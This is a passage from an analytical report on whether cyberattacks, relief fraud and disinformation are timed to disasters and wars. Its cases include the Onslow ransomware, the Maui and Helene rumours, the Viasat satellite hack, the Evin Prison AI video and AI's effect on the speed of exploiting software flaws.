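An attack so soon after the storm would be a remarkable coincidence for this one utility, but people would have noticed an attack on any of the many public bodies in the storm's path. Suppose a storm damages an area with 1,000 towns, schools, hospitals and utilities, each with a 2% chance of a serious ransomware attack in a year. On average, 2.3 of them will suffer one within six weeks of the storm, and the chance of at least one is 90%. With 300 organisations and a yearly risk of 1%, the chance is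 still 29%. These risks are invented, but they show that a single case is weak evidence of deliberate timing.

The way the infection arrived also suggests the timing was chance. *North Carolina's water and sewer service suffers cyber attack*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes Emotet as spreading through a network of hijacked computers that send spam. Such spam goes to huge numbers of addresses, whether or not there is a storm. The criminals could still have picked Onslow from a list of infected networks because of the storm, much as the FBI describes gangs picking companies in the middle of a merger.

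The size of the ransom demand fits poorly with the idea that the attackers chose the victim for its desperation. SecureWorld reported a demand equivalent to $5,000, while Ryuk's operators normally asked for 15 to 50 bitcoin, or at least $90,000 at the time. Attackers exploiting a victim's desperation would probably have asked for more than usual. However, the $5,000 figure comes from one report, and Northey (2021), in *Colonial hack reveals major threats to water sector*, called the amount undisclosed.

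The search for the intruders could also explain the date. They may have seen specialists closing in and launched the ransomware before they lost access, as the model of waiting predicts. No published evidence shows whether the search or the storm better explains the timing. Antova called it "entirely possible" that the attackers had taken advantage of the timing, but offered no evidence beyond the dates. The FBI was still investigating in April 2019 and declined to comment.

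### The "weather weapon" campaign after the Maui fires

The fires that destroyed the town of Lahaina on the Hawaiian island of Maui started on 8 August 2023 and killed about 100 people. Two days later Stew Peters, an American internet personality, posted that only a "Directed Energy Weapon" could do such damage. American extremists had blamed the same imaginary weapon for earlier wildfires in California. According to *Converging Narratives on Hawaii Wildfires Advance Different Influencers' Objectives* (2023), by the security company Recorded Future, the post had more than 430,000 views by the end of the month.

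A Chinese version appeared on 14 August. Wang and Xu (2023), who work for the news-reliability rating company NewsGuard, traced it in *Pro-China Disinformation Campaign Claims US Started Maui Fires* to an article on the Chinese platform 163.com. The article claimed that Britain's intelligence service MI6 had caught the US military testing a "weather weapon". Posts in other languages followed at least two days later. Wang and Xu found 85 accounts and blogs spreading the story on 14 platforms, and Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* counts posts in at least 31 languages. Many posts carried AI-generated pictures of burning roads and houses. Others linked to a video said to show a laser attack, but it was footage of an electrical transformer exploding in Chile.

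Hardly anyone seems to have seen the campaign's posts. Where the platforms published figures, Wang and Xu counted 40 views and 564 interactions by 5 September. A single Korean post had 341 reposts, all by Arabic-language accounts, and more than 90 replies, mostly irrelevant compliments such as "You really look gorgeous". If the total includes that post, about three-quarters of all the interactions came from it, and most of those look automated. Several platforms publish no view counts, so the audience was larger than 40. However, Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* found little evidence that this campaign or similar ones had swayed opinion.

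The campaign was opportunistic. Meta had been tracking the spam network behind some of the accounts since 2019. Microsoft links the network to the Chinese Communist Party, but Wang and Xu could not establish whether the government was directly involved. The same network took up a train derailment in Kentucky that November, again about a week after the event, which is too late to exploit the initial lack of information.

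Clint Watts, who runs Microsoft's threat analysis centre, thought the operators were building accounts for later use, as Russia did before the 2016 US election. *China sows disinformation about Maui fires using new techniques*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, quotes him saying "This would be Russia in 2015." If he was right, the operators were prepositioning and using the fire as practice. But accounts need followers to be useful, and these seem to have gained almost none.

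Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Mistrust on cause of Maui fire fueled by Chinese disinformation* (2023) takes a more serious view, describing online falsehoods, stoked by China, as a major cause of mistrust among some survivors. The mistrust was real, but the view counts and the government's failures make American posts the likelier source. Hawaii's warning sirens had stayed silent, and federal help came late.

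Russia concentrated on those failures. On 9 August, a day after the fires began, a Russian campaign started pushing the phrase "Hawaii, not Ukraine", which passed through right-wing American accounts to Russian state media and reached thousands of users. The campaign did not have to invent a weapon because many Americans were already angry about the relief effort. Defenders can rebut a story about an invented weapon with a fact-check, but they can answer complaints about late relief only by improving the relief.

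### Home-grown rumours after Hurricane Helene

Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in late September 2024 and killed at least 231 people. Rumours spread as soon as it came ashore, and most of the prominent people spreading them were American. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, examined 33 posts on X containing claims that officials had debunked. ISD's *Hurricane Helene brews up storm of online falsehoods and threats* (2024) puts their combined views at more than 160 million by 7 October. A post by Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, about unnamed people who "control the weather" had 41.5 million views. The 33 posts were picked for their popularity, so they cannot show how common the rumours were, but these numbers are far larger than the Chinese campaign's.

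Amber Silver, who teaches emergency management at the University at Albany, told Michigan Public (2024) that talk of man-made storms is normal after a big hurricane, but that its scale after Helene was unexpected. A more practical rumour was that the $750 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) offers survivors for immediate needs was a loan, and that FEMA would seize the homes of people who failed to repay it, which gave anyone who believed it a reason to refuse help.

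Some people refused FEMA's help. New Lines Magazine's *How Hurricane Helene Spawned a Storm of Disinformation* recounts a radio caller's story about his father-in-law near Asheville, who had lost almost everything but would accept nothing from FEMA because he thought it would take his house. Chuck Edwards, the area's Republican congressman, said the falsehoods had done more harm than most people realised. The police arrested a man who had threatened FEMA workers, and for a few days some teams in North Carolina worked from fixed sites instead of going door to door. When FEMA published corrections, hostile accounts called them a cover-up.

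These incidents show that the rumours harmed relief work, but not how much. Nobody has published a count of the survivors who turned down aid because of the rumours. Researchers could estimate the number by comparing applications for aid in areas with similar damage but different exposure to the rumours, though areas where people distrust the government would probably have had fewer applications anyway.

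Russian media and fake accounts also joined in. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2024), Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue said that foreign actors were "simply pouring gasoline on fires that already exist". If she is right, removing every Russian account would have left most of the problem in place.

### AI-made images and Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 5 storm on 28 October 2025, four weeks after OpenAI launched its video generator Sora as an app. The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* reports that AFP journalists found dozens of fake videos the day before landfall, most with Sora's watermark. One popular clip showed sharks in a hotel pool, and another showed Kingston's airport in ruins. Such videos drew millions of views, according to KSL's *Phony AI-generated videos of Hurricane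 Melissa flood social media sites*. The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates* reports that TikTok removed at least two dozen.

Counts like these overrepresent the fakes that are easiest to spot. A video without a watermark can pass as real and never be counted. EBU Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* describes an unlabelled clip with almost half a million views. Spotlight's journalists confirmed it was AI-generated only because Google had a detector for hidden marks in videos made with its own tools.

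Videos of apparent Jamaicans partying, swimming and jet-skiing as the storm approached were probably more dangerous than the shark clips, because they could have persuaded viewers there was no need to take shelter. There is no evidence on how many people in Jamaica saw these videos, or whether anyone stayed put because of them.

Hardly any of this fake disaster footage looks like an attack. Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI* traced a popular clip of the storm's eye to a TikTok account that makes simulated disasters. The original caption had a warning that the clip was not real, but the warning disappeared as other people copied the clip. Some people make fakes because attention earns them money. *AI's latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* (Vargas, 2026) described people doing this with disaster footage from Venezuela and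 China in July 2026.

Old footage still deceives people too. Floods and mudslides in Nepal on 26 August 2026 killed at least 616 people. *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026) reports that the debris reached the valley floor at about 8:30 a.m. and that the first falsely labelled video was online by lunchtime. *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster* (Nicholas) found that the false images were a mixture of AI-generated images and footage of real floods in other countries.

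AI material seems to spread somewhat further than other falsehoods. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) examined misinformation of all kinds, and counted a post as viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all posts in the study, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common. The study did not look at disasters separately.

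### Relief fraud

Fraud is the most common form of attack timed to a disaster and has the best evidence. Criminals cannot impersonate a relief programme before it exists, so the timing of this fraud is not a coincidence. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 16% of FEMA's payments to individuals, or roughly $1 billion, were improper and potentially fraudulent. Some of those payments were honest mistakes, so fraud accounted for only part of that total.

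Criminals also defraud survivors directly. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton and the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, they bought advertisements posing as federal aid programmes, according to a report summarised by the Social Science Research Council. After Chile's 2010 earthquake, criminals pushed web pages carrying malware to the top of search results. A survivor who enters personal details in a fake aid form may lose the real payment, because the criminal can use them to claim it first.

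### Why the fear outruns the cases

Among well-documented destructive cyberattacks in the weeks after a natural disaster, Onslow may be the only one that the victim has called deliberate. According to the 2015 Route Fifty guide, the United States had not yet seen a cyberattack explicitly timed to a natural disaster. Of the four incidents the guide offered as warnings, only the Chilean search results were an attack that exploited a natural disaster. The others were a false report of explosions at the White House from a hijacked news account, an attack on a police website during unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, and a wrong evacuation route that a member of the public posted by mistake during a wildfire.

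Counting pandemics as disasters would lengthen the list. In March 2020, the day after the Czech government declared a state of emergency over COVID-19, a cyberattack forced a large hospital in Brno to shut down its network and postpone operations. But the emergency phase of the pandemic lasted for years, so almost any attack on a hospital in that period would count.

The record is probably incomplete. A small utility that restores its files may tell nobody, and Antova praised Onslow for disclosing its attack so quickly. But an attack that stopped an evacuation or cut off a city's water after a storm would be hard to hide.

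Attackers have reasons not to wait for a disaster. A given county may go a decade between major disasters, and criminals in the Sophos cases usually had only days before someone detected them. A government with durable access could wait longer, but it would gain little from worsening a hurricane unless it was also in a conflict with that country. The more plausible danger is a gang that already has access to many networks and notices that one of them is in a flood zone.

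Fear of attacks during disasters grows for understandable reasons. Planners of exercises such as the US Army's Jack Voltaic series combine a storm with a hack to test everyone at once, and audiences can come to see the scenario as a forecast. Some of the people who warn about such attacks sell protection against them. People can also easily slip from knowing that a disaster makes an attack more harmful to thinking that it makes one more likely.

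### Questions about local exposure

An emergency manager can ask these questions about a particular town, county or utility, for each hazard it faces:

1. Would the same flood, fire or power cut destroy both the main systems and their backups? When did anyone last restore a system from those backups?
2. Which essential services can staff run by hand, and for how many days? Does the storm plan assign the same people to other work?
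3. Is there an infection on the network now that staff believe is under control?
4. Who watches for intruders if the usual team loses power or joins the repair work?
5. Which failures would the disaster not explain, and who would look into them?
6. Who can approve a new supplier, or a change to a supplier's bank details, and which checks can that person waive?
7. How would a resident who has lost every document prove a claim, and could an impostor do the same with stolen data?
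8. What did people complain about after the last disaster, and has anyone fixed it? Hostile accounts will probably start there.
9. Which residents are likely to refuse government help, and whom would they accept it from?
10. If someone threatens relief workers, who decides whether they stop visiting homes, and how will people who cannot travel get help?

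## Assessing the outbreak of a war

A government that starts a war picks the day, so its hackers can prepare in advance, while the defender may watch troops gather for weeks without knowing when the attack will come. The attacker's stakes are also unusually high in the first days, when a broken radio link could lead to a lost battle, and fear of retaliation is less of a deterrent. Reliable facts are scarce because few journalists can reach the places under attack and both sides have reasons to mislead.

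Russia combined hacking with an invasion as early as 2008. According to *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly* (2022), a study of cyber operations in wartime, several Georgian government websites went down or displayed pro-Kremlin propaganda weeks before Russian troops arrived. During the five-day war, Russian hackers controlled key parts of Georgia's internet servers.

### The attack on Viasat

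KA-SAT is a satellite that provides broadband to customers in Europe and parts of the Middle East. In February 2022 Ukraine's army and police were customers of its owner, the US company Viasat. Russian military intelligence hacked the network on 24 February, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, according to *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, 2022), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

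Viasat's chief information security officer, Mark Colaluca, described the attack in a talk the following year. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports these steps:

1. At about 6 p.m. on 23 February, an attacker tried several times to log in to the private connection that administrators used to reach the network's control servers in northern Italy. The attempts failed.
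2. Hours later the attacker found a login that worked.
3. The attacker sent the modems a program, now known as Acid Rain, that wiped their memory. It disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems on the network.
4. The attacker also flooded the servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so that modems that had dropped off the network could not rejoin it.

The flooding continued for several weeks. Some modems were still offline more than two weeks after the attack, and Viasat shipped tens of thousands of replacements.

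Most of the customers who lost service were outside Ukraine. In Germany, operators lost their remote connection to about 6,000 wind turbines, though the turbines kept working. The operators had little reason to see themselves as targets in a war between Russia and Ukraine, but they shared a supplier with the Ukrainian army. The US National Security Agency had expected attacks on defence contractors, but one of its officials said an attack on a satellite internet provider took it by surprise. An institution far from the fighting therefore needs to know which of its suppliers also serve one of the armies.

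If Colaluca's account is complete, the attackers broke in only hours before they struck. They must have built the malware earlier, and Colaluca said that they had highly technical knowledge of the network. Entering late gave Viasat little time to find them, and a search for intruders in January might have found nothing. It was also risky, because the attack might have failed if no login had worked that night. The failed login attempts on the evening of 23 February may have been the best warning available. But Colaluca could describe only the intrusion that Viasat found, so the attackers may have been inside the network before.

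### How much did the attack help the invasion?

In early March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters that the Viasat hack had caused a "really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. Many people took this to mean that the army had lost contact with its troops. Zhora later said in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the satellite service was only a backup. The army relied mainly on landlines, which kept working, so commanders could still coordinate their forces.

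Critics accused Zhora of backtracking and objected that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed a satellite link once Russia had jammed their radios. Zero Day's reporter checked a recording of the press conference and found that Zhora had never said the loss was military. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian army said too few units had Viasat equipment for the attack to have had a huge effect.

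Some Ukrainian commanders near Kyiv lost contact with their troops in the first days. They blamed jamming, but Bateman points out that soldiers in battle might not have known whether jamming or hacking had cut their link. He calls it plausible but unconfirmed that the Viasat attack made matters worse. Ukraine and Viasat both had reasons to play down the harm they suffered. A count of the front-line units that depended on Viasat terminals on the morning of the attack would do much to settle the question, but nobody has published one.

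Bateman quotes experts who disagree sharply about the attack. In Dmitri Alperovitch's view, no other cyber operation carried out during a war may have had as much strategic impact. James Lewis thought it gave Russia no military advantage in the end. Both could nearly be right, because few countries have used destructive cyberattacks in a war, so one could have more impact than any other and still achieve little.

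### Russian cyberattacks after the first week

Russia launched its largest wave of data-wiping attacks as it invaded Ukraine. Microsoft, which was helping to defend Ukrainian networks, found destructive attacks on 22 organisations in the first week of the war, about three a week over the next five weeks, and about one a week from mid-April to late June. Mandiant counted attacks instead of victims and found the same pattern, with five in the first week and fewer than one a week after that until October.

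Reduced monitoring probably doesn't explain such a quick fall, since Microsoft spent hundreds of millions of dollars on monitoring and securing Ukraine's networks. Bateman thinks Russia used up its stock of prepared attacks. Microsoft saw four new destructive programs in the first week and none between early April and late June. Better defence probably contributed too, because Ukraine had years of experience and unprecedented help from foreign governments and companies.

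Bateman found little evidence that Russia closely coordinated its cyberattacks with its military moves after the opening of the war. One of the stronger possible examples is a destructive cyberattack on a government agency in Dnipro, a city Russian ground forces never reached. It took place on 11 March, the day of the first major Russian strikes there. Bateman thought it might, at most, have delayed the emergency response to the missiles.

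Another case shows how easily coincidence can look like coordination. On 1 July the power company DTEK reported a failed cyberattack while Russian forces were shelling one of its plants, and Zhora called this coordination. But Russia had shelled the same plant in April and shelled it again on 18 July and 2 August. DTEK also has many other plants, and nobody said the hackers had targeted this one. Attempts to hack the company had risen in March, after it publicly supported a boycott of Russian energy.

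Microsoft also compared maps of hacking and fighting during roughly the first six weeks. The two matched, both high or both low, in 15 provinces and differed in nine. If each province had an even chance of matching, 15 or more of the 24 would match about 15% of the time.

David Cattler and Daniel Black, two NATO intelligence officials, gave the attacks more weight, arguing in April 2022 that cyber operations had been Russia's biggest military success of the war so far. The invasion was going badly, so even a modest effect could have qualified. In the first four months Russia carried out 3,654 missile strikes and only about 50 destructive cyberattacks. Kott and Paziuk (2024), in *Russian Cyber Onslaught was Blunted by Ukrainian Cyber Resilience, not Merely Security*, say that Russia partly coordinated the cyberattacks with missiles and ground advances, but find no discernible benefit to its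 campaign. They attribute this more to Ukraine's resilience than to its ability to keep intruders out.

### Do cyberattacks and fighting move together?

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, tested the connection statistically in two earlier wars. For Ukraine, they collected records of 1,841 cyberattacks between August 2013 and February 2016, and 26,289 military operations by the government and pro-Russian rebels. For the Syrian civil war, they collected records of 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence. To reduce false reports, they included only events reported by more than one source.

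They reasoned that if one side's cyberattacks put pressure on the other, the other side's violence should fall shortly after a burst of attacks, and if the attacks provoked it, its violence should rise. They found little or no effect in either war. In Ukraine, hackers on both sides even had trouble responding to battlefield events, and in Syria the timing of cyberattacks was independent of the fighting.

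Kostyuk and Zhukov suggest several reasons. Hackers outside the armed forces may not learn what is happening at the front in time to act on it. A serious attack takes time to prepare, because someone has to study the target and write the code. Victims can often repair the damage quickly, so they have little reason to change course.

Kostyuk and Zhukov's results are weak evidence about the first hour of a war. Most of the attacks they counted were minor, such as flooding websites with traffic, and the data come from conflicts in which both sides were mostly reacting to each other. Needing time to prepare is a serious obstacle for hackers responding to a surprise advance, but much less of one for those whose own government has set the date. Kostyuk and Zhukov also note that Russia's 2008 war with Georgia might contradict their findings, but it was too short for them to analyse.

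### Volunteers and their two weeks of enthusiasm

Wars also draw in volunteer hackers who learn of the fighting when everyone else does. They mostly deface websites, replacing the pages with their own message, or flood sites with traffic until they stop responding. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022), a University of Cambridge study, counted both types of attack around the invasion of Ukraine. Defacements rose immediately, with Russian sites hit first, and returned to normal after about two weeks.

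Flooding attacks began about a week later than defacements. On 2 March they hit 851 Russian victims, 511 of them at around 6 p.m. Because 60% of the day's victims came under attack at about the same time, a single organised campaign is a more likely cause than spontaneous anger. A comparable wave of attacks hit Ukraine on 10 March.

*Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025) found a similar pattern after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Low-level attacks rose immediately and faded within a few weeks, although there were far fewer than in 2022. An organisation that runs a public website on either side of a new war can therefore plan for a short surge, which may come a week after the fighting starts.

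Volunteers were even faster to announce themselves after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Iran War Monitoring the Online Threat Landscape* (2026), a running log by Graphika, which sells such monitoring, records that a pro-Iran group called for "cyber warfare experts" within two hours of the first strikes. About 15 groups were working with it. But the early attacks they claimed were few and mostly unproven, so a defender who counted claims would overestimate the danger. One group illustrated an alleged break-in with another group's old screenshots.

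### The Evin Prison video

Influence operations can also be timed to military strikes. Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day war in June 2025, and on 23 June, the day before the ceasefire, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Iranian authorities said that 80 people died. While the bombs were falling, a network of fake accounts on X posted an AI-generated video of the attack. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, a report by the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, reconstructed the sequence in Tehran time:

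- **11:17 a.m.** The first strike hits the prison, according to Human Rights Watch.
- **11:52 a.m.** An account in the network posts about an explosion at Evin.
- **12:05 p.m.** Another account posts the AI-generated video, which shows the prison entrance blowing up.
- **12:06 p.m.** The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find appears on X.
- **12:09 p.m.** An openly pro-Israeli account posts an AI-generated video of the prison burning. One of the network's accounts claims to have heard the explosions.
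- **12:18 p.m.** The strikes end.
- **12:36 p.m.** The network starts urging people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates. Its posts assure them that the area is safe.

Several international news outlets mistook the 12:05 video for real footage and republished it before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated. The network's own audience was much smaller. Its calls to go to the prison drew almost no response, except for one post with 46,000 views, and did not bring a crowd. If they had succeeded, they would have sent civilians to a site that Israel had been bombing less than half an hour earlier.

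Fittarelli and colleagues conclude that the operators probably knew about the strike in advance, since the video appeared while the strike was still under way. The timing alone does not prove this, because the video came 48 minutes after the first bomb and 13 minutes after the network's own first post, and a team that already made AI videos might have produced a short clip in that time. The researchers accept that a professional group could have worked that fast without notice, but think it less likely. They also point to a second, professionally edited video that appeared within an hour of the last strike. On 13 June, the network had also shared at least nine posts about supposed unrest and explosions as Israel's first attacks were beginning.

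The accounts, more than 50 in all, were created in 2023 but published 99.5% of their posts after the start of January 2025. About half were registered with the same unidentified email domain.

The researchers say they cannot conclusively attribute the network. They rate the Israeli government or a contractor working for it as the most likely operator, US involvement as a "medium-high" likelihood, and any other government as unlikely. They favour Israel partly because the accounts kept to a Middle Eastern working day, though this would also fit a contractor elsewhere in that time zone. They also cite the Israeli foreign minister's repost of the fake video, but the minister may have been fooled, as the news outlets were. The strongest argument is that very few governments could have known about the strike beforehand, so confidence in the attribution depends heavily on whether the operators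 knew.

### Accounts that changed the subject overnight

Iran, or people working for it, prepared differently in 2026. In *From Texas to Tehran*, a Clemson University study, Murray and Linvill (2026) identified at least 62 accounts linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of its armed forces. Some posed as users in Scotland, England or Ireland, and others as users in Texas, California, Venezuela or Chile.

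Before the war, the British and Irish accounts attacked the Labour government and the royal family and supported Scottish independence or Irish reunification. The Spanish-language accounts opposed President Trump and US immigration raids. The Jerusalem Post (2026), whose breakdown totals 61 accounts, reports that the network started posting Iranian war propaganda 24 hours after hostilities began. The network's Instagram and Bluesky accounts followed in early March.

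The technical evidence for an Iranian connection is fairly good. Instagram's data placed eight of the nine Instagram accounts in Iran, and five accounts on X had connected through its Iranian Android app. *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that one supposedly British user left a Farsi character at the start of a hashtag, probably after forgetting to switch keyboards.

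These accounts took patience to build, and real Scottish and Irish people talked with them. The posts showed no sign of AI writing. Clemson had already exposed a similar network of more than 80 accounts in 2024. Linvill told PolitiFact that such campaigns create accounts by hand, work them into a community and later use the influence they gained.

The operators appear to have treated the outbreak of war as an emergency and redirected everything they had, rather than activating accounts they had been saving for a war. The X accounts were already active and published 59,403 original posts in total. Their subjects suited a long campaign to divide Britain and the United States, and they had followers who cared about Scottish independence, a poor audience for footage of Iranian missiles. Murray and Linvill reached a similar conclusion, writing that Iran used "all available resources", including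 some unsuited to reaching American or Israeli audiences.

The switch also exposed the accounts. Ella Murray told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the accounts were easy to link once they all posted the same footage and hashtags. X suspended most of them after the study appeared. Under the model of waiting, the stakes had risen so far that the operators were willing to use accounts they would probably lose.

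### False footage in the first week of the 2026 war

False pictures of the war with Iran spread within hours of the first strikes. By 4 March, BBC Verify's Shayan Sardarizadeh thought the conflict might already have set a record for the number of viral AI-generated images and videos, according to the European Broadcasting Union's report *AI on the frontlines*. Much of this material came from people who had no connection to governments and had different aims.

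**Governments and state-linked media.** Officials posted some of this material under their own names, so it was propaganda but not an influence operation in the strict sense. The Iranian embassy in Austria published an AI-made picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a video that used AI-generated audio to make him appear to speak Farsi. According to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), the state-linked *Tehran Times* shared an AI-made satellite image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, which drew almost a million views.

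The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a US policy institute that favours a hard line on Iran, found eight X accounts that posed as Chinese, North Korean or Russian and supported Iran. Seven began posting after the war started and one the day before. FDD says the accounts' links to other pro-Iranian accounts do not prove that Iran ran them.

BBC Verify found online creators earning money from AI-generated videos and fake satellite images of the war, which together drew hundreds of millions of views. On 3 March X said it would suspend users from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days for posting unlabelled AI-made war videos. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI Generated War Footage* (2026) notes that the rule did not stop anyone from posting such videos. Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026) reports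 that fakes were still spreading on X almost two weeks later.

*Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026), written for the Australian news agency AAP, found that many commentators and ordinary users shared old or AI-made footage as if it were new. One popular clip of a supposed drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh showed an earlier car accident. Graphika traced a false story about the deaths of Trump and Netanyahu to a post on the evening of 1 March. At least 40 more X accounts posted the same or nearly the same text within 12 hours, with no other visible link between them.

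People also rejected real pictures as fake. After an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 168 people, many of them children, X's AI tool Grok wrongly told users for hours that a genuine photograph was old. Some opponents of the Iranian government dismissed verified images as AI-generated because the lighting looked too good. The false pictures made these denials easier to believe.

Estimates of the scale need care. *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), by Cyabra, which sells tools for detecting fake accounts, counted more than 37,000 pro-Iranian items and 145 million views between 28 February and 7 March. Cyabra concluded that Iran had generated those views with tens of thousands of fake accounts, but the report attributes only 18 million "potential views" to fake accounts, about 12% of the total. The report links the activity to Iran because the themes and hashtags resemble those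 of earlier campaigns, although ordinary critics of Israel could have used the same ones.

ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two networks on X, each with about 20 accounts, whose posts drew more than a billion views in the first month. ISD found no firm evidence that a state backed them and could not tell whether the operators wanted money or influence.

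The two counts are hard to reconcile. ISD's networks averaged about 285 million views a week on X, while Cyabra's total for X in the first week comes to about 14 million. ISD counted everything the networks posted, including items that may have been accurate, and the networks may have grown during the month. Cyabra presumably missed a great deal. Neither figure measures how many people saw or believed a false picture of the war.

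### Which attacks needed months and which needed hours

Attacks on networks in these wars generally needed far more preparation than false stories did. The table separates the work attackers did well in advance from the work they left until the fighting began or was about to begin.

| Attack | Work done beforehand | Work left until the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Viasat | Studying the network, writing the malware | Logging in, wiping the modems |
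| Data-wiping attacks on Ukraine | Writing the malware, probably entering the networks | Launching |
| Evin Prison video | Creating accounts, probably learning of the strike | Posting, possibly making the video |
| IRGC-linked accounts | Months or years of winning followers | Changing the subject |
| Volunteers' website attacks | Little or nothing | Choosing targets and attacking |
| Most false war footage | Nothing | Making or finding a clip |

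Long preparation gives defenders more time to find the attacker. In April 2022 a unit of Russian military intelligence tried to shut off electricity in part of Ukraine, after entering a power company's network in February or earlier. Zhora said the plan was to cut power to up to two million people. Ukraine's emergency response team and the security company ESET stopped the attack while it was in progress. Viasat's defenders, by contrast, may have had only one night to find their intruders.

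Years of preparation seem to have done little to spread false stories. Clemson thought the IRGC-linked accounts had relatively limited reach, while the 41 accounts ISD studied drew more than a billion views, and many of those had bought X's verification badge only in February or March. The comparison is rough, because the networks posted different material. Still, a sensational video that X recommended to strangers probably reached more people than a carefully built Scottish persona. A defender who watches only for long-established accounts would miss the ones that reach most of the audience.

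Slow operators can miss the period of uncertainty. Graphika saw only one account from Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, post about the strikes in the first days. A group of 26 likely Spamouflage accounts became active only on 10 March, a delay similar to the one after the Maui fires. The fastest false material came from people who could post without approval.

Some defenders had prepared too. The European Union listed the IRGC as a terrorist organisation on 19 February 2026, nine days before the war, which gave police a legal basis to act against its online accounts. Between February and April, Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated the removal of thousands of these accounts across 19 countries.

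## Adjusting the estimate for attackers who use AI

In the wars since 2022, attackers generally needed months to prepare an attack on a network and hours to spread a false story. AI now does some of the slow work, such as searching software for flaws and writing code to exploit them. It also lets more people carry out attacks that once took a skilled team. That makes attacks more common and perhaps more harmful, but it does not settle when they will come. AI could affect their timing in three ways:

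- Attackers may react faster. If they can produce a convincing video, or a working attack on a known flaw, within hours of an event, they can use windows that nobody saw coming.
- Attackers may produce more. If they can keep up pressure all year, they have less reason to save their effort for one moment.
- Flaws may expire sooner. If defenders also find flaws faster, persistence falls and waiting pays less.

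Faster reactions would make attacks cluster more around windows. Higher volume and shorter-lived flaws might spread them more evenly over the year.

### How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

Attackers can use an unscheduled window only if they are ready before it closes. Suppose a storm stops a county's IT staff from installing software fixes for three days, and a software company releases a fix on the first day. Attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. If they need five days to build a working attack, they will miss the window, but if they need 12 hours, they will have about two and a half days to use it.

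Investigators measure this speed as the time to exploit, which runs from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the flaw. Google, which now owns Mandiant, put the average at 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 it was about −1 day. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's annual report on the cases it investigates, estimates −7 days for 2025.

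The average can be negative because attackers use some flaws before a fix exists. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it. The average is (9 × 5 − 115) / 10, or −7 days, although attackers used nine of the ten flaws only after the fix. Kutscher's conclusion from the −7, that exploitation "routinely" comes before a fix, may be true, but an average cannot establish it. The share of flaws that attackers used before the fix would be more informative. Installing fixes quickly protects against flaws that attackers first use after the fix is released. Against the others, a defender can only limit what an intruder can reach.

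The latest average may also be too low. If Mandiant groups flaws by the year they were fixed, the average cannot yet include the long delays for flaws fixed in 2025 that will first be attacked in 2027.

AI cannot have started this trend, because language models that could write working attacks did not exist in 2018. By 2024, 64 days of the 70-day fall had already happened. One explanation that does not involve AI is the growing market for zero-day exploits, which Axelrod and Iliev expected to bring earlier attacks. Kutscher did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures.

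Verizon's yearly study of data breaches (2026) found that 31% began with an exploited flaw, making this a more common starting point than stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years. The study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), so it predates the latest AI models. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the researchers blamed the rise more on organisations falling behind with fixes than on AI. The average time to install a fix had grown by almost two weeks.

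Some accounts of the study attribute more to AI than the study does. The headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's cyber emergency team, ThaiCERT, attributes the whole 31% to AI-assisted attacks, but Verizon's figure includes every breach that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not the attackers used AI. ThaiCERT also relays the study's claim that attackers can now do in hours what once took them months, which would matter a great deal in a short window.

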